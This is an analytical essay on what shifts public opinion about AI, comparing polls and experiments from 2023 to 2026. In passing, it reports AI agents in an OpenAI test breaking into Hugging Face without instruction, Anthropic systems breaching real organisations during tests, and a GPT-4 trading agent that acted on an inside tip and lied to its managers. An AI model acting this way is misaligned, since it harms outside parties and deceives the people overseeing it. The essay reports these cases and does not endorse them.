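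News coverage fits best, partly because it is such a broad explanation. It reached the four-fifths of adults who had never used ChatGPT, and it continued throughout the eight months. Concern also rose by nearly the same amount in both parties, from 45% to 59% among Republicans and from 31% to 46% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Similar increases would be expected if everyone was reacting to the same stories, whereas a cue from one party's leaders would normally move one side more than the other.

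But those stories covered the chatbot, the warnings, cheating in schools, lost jobs and Microsoft's race with Google. Since concern rose faster than the share of people who had heard a lot about AI, the content of the coverage probably mattered as well as the amount. A Pew survey in early March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release and before the letter, would have resolved much of the uncertainty.

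The national rise lasted, but the rise among Republicans mostly did not. By June 2026 the Republican figure had fallen back to 49%, just four points above its 2022 level, so if the events of 2023 alarmed Republicans, the alarm had mostly worn off. The Democratic figure had climbed to 56%. Most of the movement since 2023 came from the ends of the political spectrum, with concern up from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and down 14 points among conservative Republicans. The national figure stayed flat because these changes offset each other.

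### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

The events of July to September 2026 came closer than either earlier case to the kind of shock that people say will change public opinion. AI systems did something harmful that nobody had told them to do, and prominent people in the industry then said that worse could follow.

- **11–13 July:** Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) recounts how the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
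- **30 July:** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its systems had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.
- **26 August:** METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Early September:** A researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. On 9 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.
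- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed.
- **Late September:** OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House and announced a voluntary agreement under which the companies would police themselves.

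Pollsters published many polls in the second half of September, but few of their questions had been asked before in the same words. The table shows the most useful series. Pew's ends about two weeks before the break-in, so it provides a baseline. Annenberg's is close to a baseline, because only its last few days of interviews took place after the attack was disclosed.

| % of US adults | Up to July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
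|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44 (Apr 2025), 55 (Mar 2026) | – | 53 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | – | 36 | 39 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42 (Feb–Mar 2026), 39 (Jun–Jul 2026) | – | – |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50 (2025), 52 (Jun 2026) | – | – |
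| Concerned AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42 (2023) | – | 61 |
| Concerned AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45 (2023) | – | 44 |

### What changed between spring and September

Quinnipiac's is the best of these comparisons because it has two readings before the break-in and one after the warnings. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. For the September poll, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between the 24th and the 27th, with a margin of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Combining the two in the usual way gives a margin of 4.8 points for the change. The measured fall from 55% to 53% could therefore reflect anything from a seven-point fall to a three-point rise, though a surge in pessimism as large as the one in 2023 would have shown up.

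Pessimism could still have fallen between March and early July and then risen again because of the incidents. The Annenberg panel makes this less likely because it shows no sign of a large dip, though its question was different. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative fell by 2.4 points between spring and early summer, well within the margin of error, and by 1.4 points among the people Annenberg interviewed twice.

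The more serious objection is that Quinnipiac asked about the wrong thing. The agents attacked a software company, which didn't affect most people's day-to-day lives. Someone could conclude from the news that AI companies are losing control of their systems and still expect AI to be useful for planning meals. The result is good evidence that the events didn't turn people against AI in general, but it provides little evidence about whether they made people more afraid of AI acting on its own.

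Much of the earlier souring of opinion clearly came before the break-in. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share saying the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share of employed people concerned that their own job would become obsolete rose from 21% to 30%; it had been 24% in May 2023. Gallup's finding that the share saying AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% was public by 29 July, when Semafor reported it, so at most the first two weeks of the story could have influenced it.

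Not every poll series showed a change that year. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, the same share as in June 2025. But none of these polls suggests that the public was content until July 2026 and then became concerned because of the agents.

Only the Reuters/Ipsos pair separates the incidents from the September warnings at all. Its August reading came after Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, and its September interviews ended on the 20th, eight days after Amodei's essay. The three-point difference would therefore mostly reflect the resignation, the other warnings and the essay. But, as explained earlier, a change of that size could be due to chance. Reuters/Ipsos also first asked the question in March, so there is no long record of how much the answers change in an ordinary month.

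YouGov's question about extinction comes closer to what the warnings were about, and it showed a large increase among liberals, of 19 points. But the polls were more than three years apart, so it is hard to tell when the increase happened. Pew had already found an 18-point rise in general concern among liberal Democrats between 2023 and June 2026. Much of YouGov's increase could therefore have come before the break-in. Conservatives' answers did not change, though they could read about the same attack. That counts against the idea that the break-in would raise concern whatever people's politics. Either the two sides interpreted it differently, or it wasn't what moved the liberals.

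Questions about the pace of AI show how a change in the answer options can look like a change in opinion. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a YouGov poll of 25–27 July, less than two weeks after the attack became public, 63% said too quickly, 24% about right and 2% too slowly. The eight-point fall in the first answer can be explained by the July figures adding up to 89% rather than 100%, presumably because they left room for people who weren't sure. Among those who chose one of the three answers in July, the shares were 71%, 27% and 2%, the same as in May. If the rest of the wording was close enough, views among people with an opinion hadn't changed.

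Similar care is needed with people who say they have cut down on AI because of the warnings. Among Annenberg's respondents, the share who said they used AI almost every day had already fallen from 22% in February–March to 16% in June–July, and the share who said they never used it had risen from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain some of this, although daily use fell in every age group, including the over-65s. Anyone who asked about cutting down in September would have picked up part of that earlier fall. The answers are also self-reported, and people who have just read that AI might kill everyone may prefer to say they are using it less, whether or not they are.

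### Single polls from September and October

The remaining polls are snapshots. They show what people thought after the warnings, but not whether the warnings had changed their minds.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac asked directly which of the two was more concerning, two months after agents had attacked a company by themselves, and 52% still chose harm by humans using AI, against 33% who chose autonomous agents. There is no earlier reading for comparison, so the 33% may have been much lower before the attack.

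Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) also breaks down the answers by 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, but 58% on the left wanted a pause in development, compared with 44% on the right, so people who agree about the danger can evidently disagree about the remedy. CBS likewise found that views didn't closely follow party, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The surveys were held within about a week of each other, so the difference must come mainly from the questions or the samples.

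Several polls found that people preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. About a third weren't sure or didn't answer, which suggests that many hadn't made up their minds about an idea that had been in the headlines for about a week. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support for regulation was already high in March, when 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

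In a CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first, while 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. Many Americans apparently want both safety and a lead over other countries, and their answers depend on whether the pollster makes them choose.

Public opinion looked much the same by October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

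An October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the September poll that Ipsos conducted for Reuters three weeks earlier, 39% saw a negative impact and 11% a positive one. The 18-point difference in the negative share is weak evidence that opinion worsened, because half of the Reuters sample gave neither answer, while almost nobody in the October poll was undecided. Both shares grow when undecided people have to pick a side, and the positive share grew even more than the negative one.

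One item in the ABC poll does match what the agents did. From a list of possible consequences of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. Majorities in every party and age group saw a high risk of hacking, whereas 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. We would expect this pattern if the demonstration had changed opinion, since the belief closest to the incident was the most widespread and the least partisan. But hacking is a familiar fear, and it might well have topped the list in June.

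### Separating the incidents from the warnings

Even a clear change in opinion between June and late September could have come from the incidents or the warnings about them, and the dates alone can't separate their effects. The seven weeks between the disclosure of the break-in and the first week of September were long enough for a poll. But only the Reuters/Ipsos question has readings in both August and September, and it has none from just before the break-in.

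More polls would have helped only up to a point, because the incidents and the warnings were not independent. Hardly anyone saw the agents attack Hugging Face. People learned of it from companies, researchers and journalists, who told them at the same time how serious it was. Kommersant, for instance, attributed the public's alarm to both Amodei's appeal and the attack in the same article. The resignation and the essay also came after two months of incidents, and might have attracted far less attention in a year without them. If the break-in mattered mainly because it made the warnings believable, there is no single answer to how much of the change was due to each.

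In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing them with people who hadn't wouldn't reliably show the effect of the warnings, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Comparisons of AI users with non-users have the same flaw. To separate the effects of the attack and the warning, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to read about only the attack, only the warning or both. Even that would measure the effect of reading an article in a survey, rather than the effect of living through two months of coverage.

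The timing of the polls also leaves open whether any reaction lasted. All the September polls fell within about two weeks of Amodei's essay, and the October polls measured the level of opinion rather than changes in it. The best check would be for Pew to repeat its question several months after the warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) conducted its last survey on 22–28 June, about two weeks before the break-in. The national figure has been so steady since 2023 that a five-point rise would stand out, although by then the midterm elections could also explain it.

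## Experiments in which people use AI or watch it work

In July 2023 YouGov gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office-style tasks. It encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use it. Random assignment avoids the problems of comparing users with non-users, or of comparing polls taken before and after an event.

### Three tasks with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested whether people who see what AI can do start to fear for their jobs. Participants first improved a harsh, misspelt email about a workplace dispute. They then judged how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, one for a universal basic income and one against. Finally, they answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school entrance test. Straight after these tasks, they answered questions about jobs, AI and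 social policy. The survey took about 28 minutes and paid double YouGov's usual rate, with a bonus for the best tenth of each group.

The results compare everyone encouraged to use ChatGPT with everyone told not to, whether or not they complied. This preserves the random assignment. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors Haslberger and colleagues report.

| Agree, or think it likely | Told to do without ChatGPT (%) | Encouraged to use it (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
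|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 (3.1 to 14.5) |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 (1.4 to 13.6) |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 (−7.4 to 2.0) |
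| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill within five years | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 (−3.3 to 3.7) |

Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and less keen on limiting it, but had no clear effect on fears for their own jobs. The largest change was in the share who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity, which fell by about a fifth. This is surprising, because tidying up an email has almost no bearing on whether AI could endanger humanity. Perhaps people who had just had a good experience with AI answered any question about it more favourably. That would fit Zaller's idea that people answer from whatever is most on their minds, and the effect might then fade as the experience became less fresh. Haslberger and colleagues asked only once, minutes after the tasks, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

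Other answers also suggest that some of the change was shallow. The ChatGPT group placed themselves a third of a point further left on an eleven-point political scale, and few people change their politics in half an hour. Haslberger and colleagues suspect that participants wanted to be consistent with the greater support they had just expressed for government retraining schemes. When participants wrote about AI and the labour market in their own words, the ChatGPT group wrote no more positively than the other group.

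Before collecting any data, Haslberger and colleagues registered the hypotheses that users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. They found the opposite, so the result isn't wishful analysis. It could still be partly a demand effect, because people encouraged to use ChatGPT may guess that the researchers hope they will like it. Members of the comparison group had ChatGPT accounts but were told not to use them, and having to work through a law school passage unaided may have affected their answers. Haslberger and colleagues had piloted a group that heard nothing about AI beforehand, but dropped it because its answers were worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway.

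All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts. Only 5,350 of the 34,211 people YouGov screened that spring had one. Haslberger and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, since complete beginners might have been more impressed. That is plausible for people who hadn't got round to trying ChatGPT, but less so for people who had avoided it because they disliked the idea and might have resented being asked to use it. The participants weren't all enthusiasts, as 23% never used their accounts and only 30% used them weekly, and the results were similar without the frequent users. But two-thirds were men and nearly four-fifths had degrees, and the experiment can't show how the other 84% of people YouGov screened would have reacted.

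The journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2025), puts less emphasis on the change in attitudes. Its abstract highlights no increase in job fears and greater support for retraining, but doesn't mention that users became more positive about AI.

### How far a good first chat spreads

In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to have either a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Those who chatted became less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more and became more realistic about what it could do. Their fear of AI in medicine also fell. Their views of more abstract or speculative uses did not change, nor did their hope about what AI could do for society.

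This seems to conflict with the ten-point fall in the British experiment, since "a serious threat to humanity" is clearly a global sentiment. Sample size may explain much of the conflict. If Schmidt and colleagues split their participants evenly, the two groups of 110 would have to differ by about 13 points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. For Haslberger and colleagues' groups, the threshold is about six points. The smaller experiment could easily miss a ten-point effect. Its results are good evidence that a first chat affects views of the chatbot more than views of AI as a whole, but they don't show that the wider effect is zero.

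The studies also exposed people to AI in different ways. The British participants used the chatbot for something they might do at work, and most found it useful, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' participants just talked to it. A person can enjoy a conversation without concluding that the technology will improve anyone's life. The finding on medicine has some support outside the laboratory. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI*, which describes a Danish panel, also reports a link between using ChatGPT and seeing benefits in medical AI.

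Other experiments with conversation mostly point to small or absent effects on general attitudes:

- In June 2023 Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 402 Americans either to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes or to go straight to a survey, as Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes. Most participants disagreed that AI would take over the world. The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism* links favourable views to personality, social health and familiarity with technology, and credits the chat with no effect, which suggests that any effect was small.
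- In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot and, for comparison, kept a journal. Their average attitude to chatbots was 3.37 after the conversations and 3.40 after the journal. The data were about six times as likely if the conversations made no difference as if they made one.
- *Attitudes towards AI counseling* measured attitudes before and after a session with a counselling chatbot. They didn't change significantly, whether people believed they were talking to a machine or to a human.

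These samples are too small to rule out modest changes. But these experiments offered only pleasant contact with AI, so their results weaken the case that contact alone wins people over. General attitudes shifted most clearly in the experiment where AI helped people do a job.

### Taking orders from an algorithm

People also encounter AI that makes decisions about them, and how much they like using a tool doesn't predict how they will feel about those decisions. In February 2023, researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and surveyed them three times. Just over 1,500 completed all three surveys. At the start, the workers said whether they wanted to catalogue short texts for $1 or rate comments for $3, a job described as suiting people who see the bigger picture. Three days later, the researchers told them which job they had got. They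 told some workers that an algorithm had decided and others that a named member of staff had.

Every assignment was actually random, and both jobs were the same. Everyone read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative they were. The design therefore isolates the effect of believing that an algorithm made the assignment and the effect of getting good or bad news from it.

Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a person. They may also have rated the comments less accurately, though the evidence for this was weaker. Many of the workers who complained about the decision blamed the algorithm, and one wrote that it "doesn't know me personally".

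But having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for replacing people with algorithms in public decisions, even among workers it had supposedly turned down for the better-paid job. Four to seven days after the job, a survey that seemed to come from a different employer asked them about decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get parole and how to allocate food stamps.

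The information part of the experiment did change opinions. Each worker had rated comments on one of three topics: AI's benefits, its dangers, or fashion. Compared with the fashion group, those who read about benefits became more supportive of using algorithms in government, by about 0.04 on the study's scale. The largest estimated effect of the algorithmic boss was 0.01, and its 95% interval reached only about 0.025. The lack of an effect from the boss is informative because the experiment could detect a change as large as the one from reading a few comments.

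The changes were substantial for some individual decisions. Support for letting AI decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building was 12 points higher after the positive comments and 8 points lower after the negative ones, but support for using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. Positive comments also won over some workers who were initially sceptical.

The comments were more relevant to the survey questions than the experience was, so the results don't establish that advocacy works and experience doesn't. The comments were about AI's effects on society, which is close to the survey's subject, while the experience was about who got a $3 job, which someone could reasonably think had nothing to do with food stamps. The researchers suggest that a bad experience with automated hiring might change views on automated hiring in government and little else. That would be another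 local effect, like the one Schmidt and colleagues found with medicine.

### Watching instead of using

People watching a demonstration don't choose the task or type anything, and they may have no use for the system. The comparison researchers choose largely determines what an experiment on the effects of watching can show.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) came close to testing how people respond to news of new AI capabilities. In spring 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel each read three short passages. One group read about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's abilities with language, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and chatbots that act as romantic partners. The other group read about advances in the same three areas that didn't involve AI. The group that read about AI trusted the advances less than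 the other group did, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating.

This shows that Americans received news about AI with less trust than other science news. It doesn't show that the news lowered their trust in AI, because everyone read something before answering the questions. A person could have become more trusting after reading about the cancer test and still have trusted it less than someone else trusted a different medical advance. The researchers also asked about trust in each particular advance, not about AI in general, its long-term dangers or regulation. The experiment does suggest that the kind of capability matters. Fear explained most of the gap in trust for language, while a lack of excitement mattered most in medicine and doubts about the benefit to society mattered most in dating. These explanations are less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers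 did not randomise the feelings.

In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 710 Americans viewed artworks in an experiment on AI labels and then answered questions about AI. Anxious people rated the AI-labelled art lower, but attitudes to AI did not differ between the experimental conditions. This is only mild evidence that seeing what AI can do has no effect on attitudes, because most people already knew that AI could make pictures. A demonstration is more likely to change minds when it shows something viewers had thought impossible.

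The evidence on alarming displays is more anecdotal. On 14 February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked for two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Its replies included a wish to be human, destructive desires and a declaration of love. The Guardian's *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023) described him as apparently a changed man, and complained that the published transcript had added to a moral panic. These two journalists' reactions don't show how the average reader responded.

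### Demonstrations for policymakers

Safety organisations also give demonstrations to officials. At Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, presented a simulated trading agent built on GPT-4. The agent bought shares on an inside tip and then gave its managers a false explanation.

The public evidence on how such demonstrations affect officials is mostly anecdotal, and anecdotes are especially unreliable here. A minister who calls a demonstration sobering may have arrived worried, since worried ministers have more reason to attend a summit on AI safety. Ministers also face diplomatic pressure to say that the event was worthwhile. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley is not evidence of the demonstrations' effect, because they negotiated it beforehand and published it on the opening day.

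The organisers could run a simple test by giving a questionnaire to a random half of the delegates before the demonstration and to the other half afterwards. With 100 delegates, however, they could only distinguish a difference of about 20 points or more from chance. To detect smaller effects, they would have to repeat the test at several events. Even then, a change in officials' private answers might not lead them to vote or spend money differently.

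Experiments on the public are a poor substitute for experiments on officials. An official who watches an AI agent commit simulated fraud usually has an expert on hand to explain what it means, and may have spent months reading about AI. Someone with that background could be less impressed than an ordinary viewer, or could be one of the few people able to see why the result matters.

### Why demonstrations can push in opposite directions

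Useful and alarming demonstrations can both persuade people that AI is more capable than they thought, and so could make transformative AI seem more plausible. They differ in what they imply about who controls that capability and who gains from it. The British participants chose what to ask ChatGPT, read each answer and benefited from the help. In the break-in of July 2026, agents used their skill against a company that had never agreed to take part. If people judge AI mainly by whose interests it seems to serve, the same increase in perceived ability should please them in the first case and frighten them in the second.

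People's reactions to AI also depend on what they hear beforehand. MIT News reports on an experiment in which researchers gave people different statements about a chatbot before they used it, and warns that such statements could mislead users about an AI's motives or capabilities. Hilden reports in *The assumptions you bring into conversation with an AI bot* that this priming consistently affected people's experience. Users' expectations can also change what the chatbot writes, because it responds to their words. A hostile user and an enthusiast may therefore see different demonstrations of the same system, and each may come away more convinced. An average across both would not show that their views had diverged.

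Warnings attached to a useful AI product seem to affect mainly how people judge individual answers. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that displays warnings about risks while people use a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, and afterwards 27 of 45 described more caution, more scrutiny or less trust even when the warnings were off. The effect on overall trust in chatbots was less clear than the effect on how people checked individual answers. The researchers also note that an answer without a warning may look safer by contrast.

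### From the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026

The early experiments would be difficult to repeat today because so few people are new to AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 93% of an online sample already used at least one generative AI tool, and most of the rest had negative opinions of both its abilities and its impact. Online samples overstate use. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 21% of respondents said they never used AI, but by then they had had more than three years to try it. An experiment that gave non-users access would now mostly test people who had stayed away from AI, perhaps on purpose. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a month, or randomly give some of them an agent in place of a chatbot.

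The British result can be consistent with the national surveys, where concern did not fall as chatbots spread. If first use permanently lowered the share who see AI as a threat to humanity by ten points, and a third of American adults took up chatbots after 2023, the national figure would fall by only about three points. Two polls of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect a fall of that size, and a year of bad news about AI could cancel it out.

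How well the result applies to better systems depends on why people were reassured. Most of them said they found ChatGPT useful, and if that is what reassured them, an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon might reassure them more. But they may have been reassured by seeing its limits. In their written answers, people in the ChatGPT group focused slightly more on what current AI couldn't do and slightly less on lost jobs, and Schmidt and colleagues' participants also became more realistic about the chatbot's abilities. If seeing those limits is what reassured people, someone who relaxed after watching GPT-3.5 make mistakes could be alarmed by its more capable successors.

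We can't tell from the 2023 data which explanation is right, because the same chatbot was both useful and limited. A difference seems most likely to appear in fears about jobs. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and employers use it more widely. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that among workers "familiarity does not breed comfort", because heavy users conclude that AI matters for their own jobs. Its comparison of heavy and light users has the usual flaw that people in exposed jobs may use AI more because of those jobs.

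Agents also affect people who aren't using them. Participants in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment could read everything ChatGPT wrote and decide whether to accept it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps its user never sees, and some of them may affect a stranger. Of the early experiments, the one with the algorithmic boss comes closest to this, because its workers had a decision made about them. They resented it and worked less hard, but didn't change their minds about AI in government. However, losing a $2 bonus is a very small harm, and people might react more strongly to an agent that broke into their employer's systems.

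## Everyday exposure: chatbots, driverless cars and data centres

People who use AI think much better of it than people who don't. In a YouGov survey published in October 2026, 52% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly said its impact on society had been positive, and 22% said negative. Among people who never used it, 6% said positive and 75% negative. Of those who used it monthly, 25% said positive, as did 10% of those who used it less often, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It*.

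The British experiment with ChatGPT gives some reason to think that use causes part of this gap, but it measured opinions minutes after a few tasks. Everyday exposure is more realistic because it lasts for months or years, but its effects are harder to interpret because people mostly choose it.

### Why users and non-users differ

Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found that frequent users of AI generally trusted it more and worried about it less. Favourable views may lead people to use AI, rather than the other way round, and differences such as age may influence both use and attitudes. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell, who called causality "the biggest unanswered question". People in countries with more AI use also tended to feel better about it, but the United States was an exception. It was one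 of only three countries, with Egypt and Palestine, where negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones.

Researchers can try to control for the rival causes. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and adjusted for sex, race, education, income, party, religiosity and general attitudes to science and innovation. On seven-point scales, people who had used tools like ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher than people who hadn't on support for further AI development, but only 0.26 points lower on concern about its possible consequences. The results suggest that people can support developing AI and still worry about most of what it might do.

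The published model doesn't adjust for age, although younger adults use AI more and were less negative about it at the time. More importantly, no adjustment can establish whether people liked AI before they tried it. The concern score also combines eight outcomes, from faked election clips to robots becoming conscious, so it doesn't show whether users were less concerned about very advanced AI.

There is some direct evidence that opinions affect use. In a September 2026 Opinium poll, almost one in four British adults said that warnings about AI threatening humanity had made them stop using it or use it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of 18-to-34-year-olds said the same. Even if only half of all those who said this actually cut back, the remaining frequent users would look more favourable to AI without anyone's opinion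 of it having improved.

Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that 69% of former AI users in Britain had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 34% of daily users and 76% of people who had never used AI. Trying AI evidently doesn't guarantee approval of the companies that make it, and a survey of only current users misses many of the people whom AI disappointed.

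### A panel that began before ChatGPT

A panel study can check whether the gap between users and non-users existed before anyone had used the product. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 Danes in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They asked the same people again in 2024, by which time 1,195 of them had tried ChatGPT.

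| View of AI in healthcare (%) | Tried ChatGPT: 2022 | 2024 | Change | Did not try it: 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5 | 55.7 | −5.8 | 35.1 | 29.3 | −5.8 |
| Benefits and risks equal | 16.9 | 19.9 | +3.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 | +0.3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7 | 7.2 | +4.5 | 3.5 | 6.6 | +3.1 |
| Don't know | 18.9 | 17.2 | −1.7 | 42.7 | 45.1 | +2.4 |

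In 2024, people who had tried ChatGPT were 26 points more likely than those who hadn't to think the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. The gap between the same two groups was also 26 points in 2022, before anyone in either group had used ChatGPT. With only the 2024 survey, it could have looked as if ChatGPT had caused the difference. The people who later tried ChatGPT were younger, better educated and more likely to be men.

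Isaksen and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between people who gave the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure then, 29% of ChatGPT users moved to seeing mainly benefits, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of making that move rather than staying unsure were about three times as high for users (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users.

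The share of users in the "benefits" group fell by exactly as much as the share of non-users, even though users were more likely to stay in the group if they started there and to join it if they didn't. This happened because far more users started out positive, so more of them could become less positive. About 18% of all users left the group and 12% joined it, compared with 17% and 11% of non-users.

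The totals suggest that ChatGPT made no difference to how favourable people were, but the comparison of people with the same starting answer suggests that it made them more favourable. I lean towards the totals because one survey answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks.

 

A technology enthusiast may have answered "don't know" in 2022 because they had never thought about AI in hospitals, and later settled on the answer typical of enthusiasts. If such people were also more likely to try ChatGPT, the pattern would appear even if using it changed nothing. Comparing the totals also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number of points without ChatGPT. If the general shift towards negative views was strongest among enthusiasts, using ChatGPT may have kept some of them from becoming more negative.

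The evidence that use reduces uncertainty is stronger because both comparisons support it. "Don't know" answers became slightly rarer among users and more common among non-users. But in the totals, users moved towards "equal" and "risks", so becoming surer didn't always mean becoming more favourable.

Opinion became more cautious overall, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found a similar shift in Switzerland, where acceptance fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios between early 2022 and summer 2023. The Danish participants averaged 65 years old, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of those who had tried ChatGPT used it often. Heavy use among younger people could have a different effect, and a view about AI in hospitals is quite different from a view about AI that transforms society.

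### How use and concern can rise together

AI use in the United States grew quickly while opinion worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

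Using a tool without trusting it is reasonable when its mistakes do little harm. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft and throw away a bad answer. Trust in accuracy is only one kind of trust, as Diego-Rosell pointed out about Gallup's own question. A person may believe that a chatbot gets most facts right and still doubt that the company behind it will protect their privacy.

National figures can show AI use growing while opinion of AI worsens, partly because the two changes can happen among different people. In YouGov's October figures, 55% of American adults used AI at least weekly, and 22% of those users thought its impact on society was negative. These critics made up about 12% of all adults. Since 39% of all adults gave a negative answer, more than two-thirds of those who did so used AI less than weekly or not at all.

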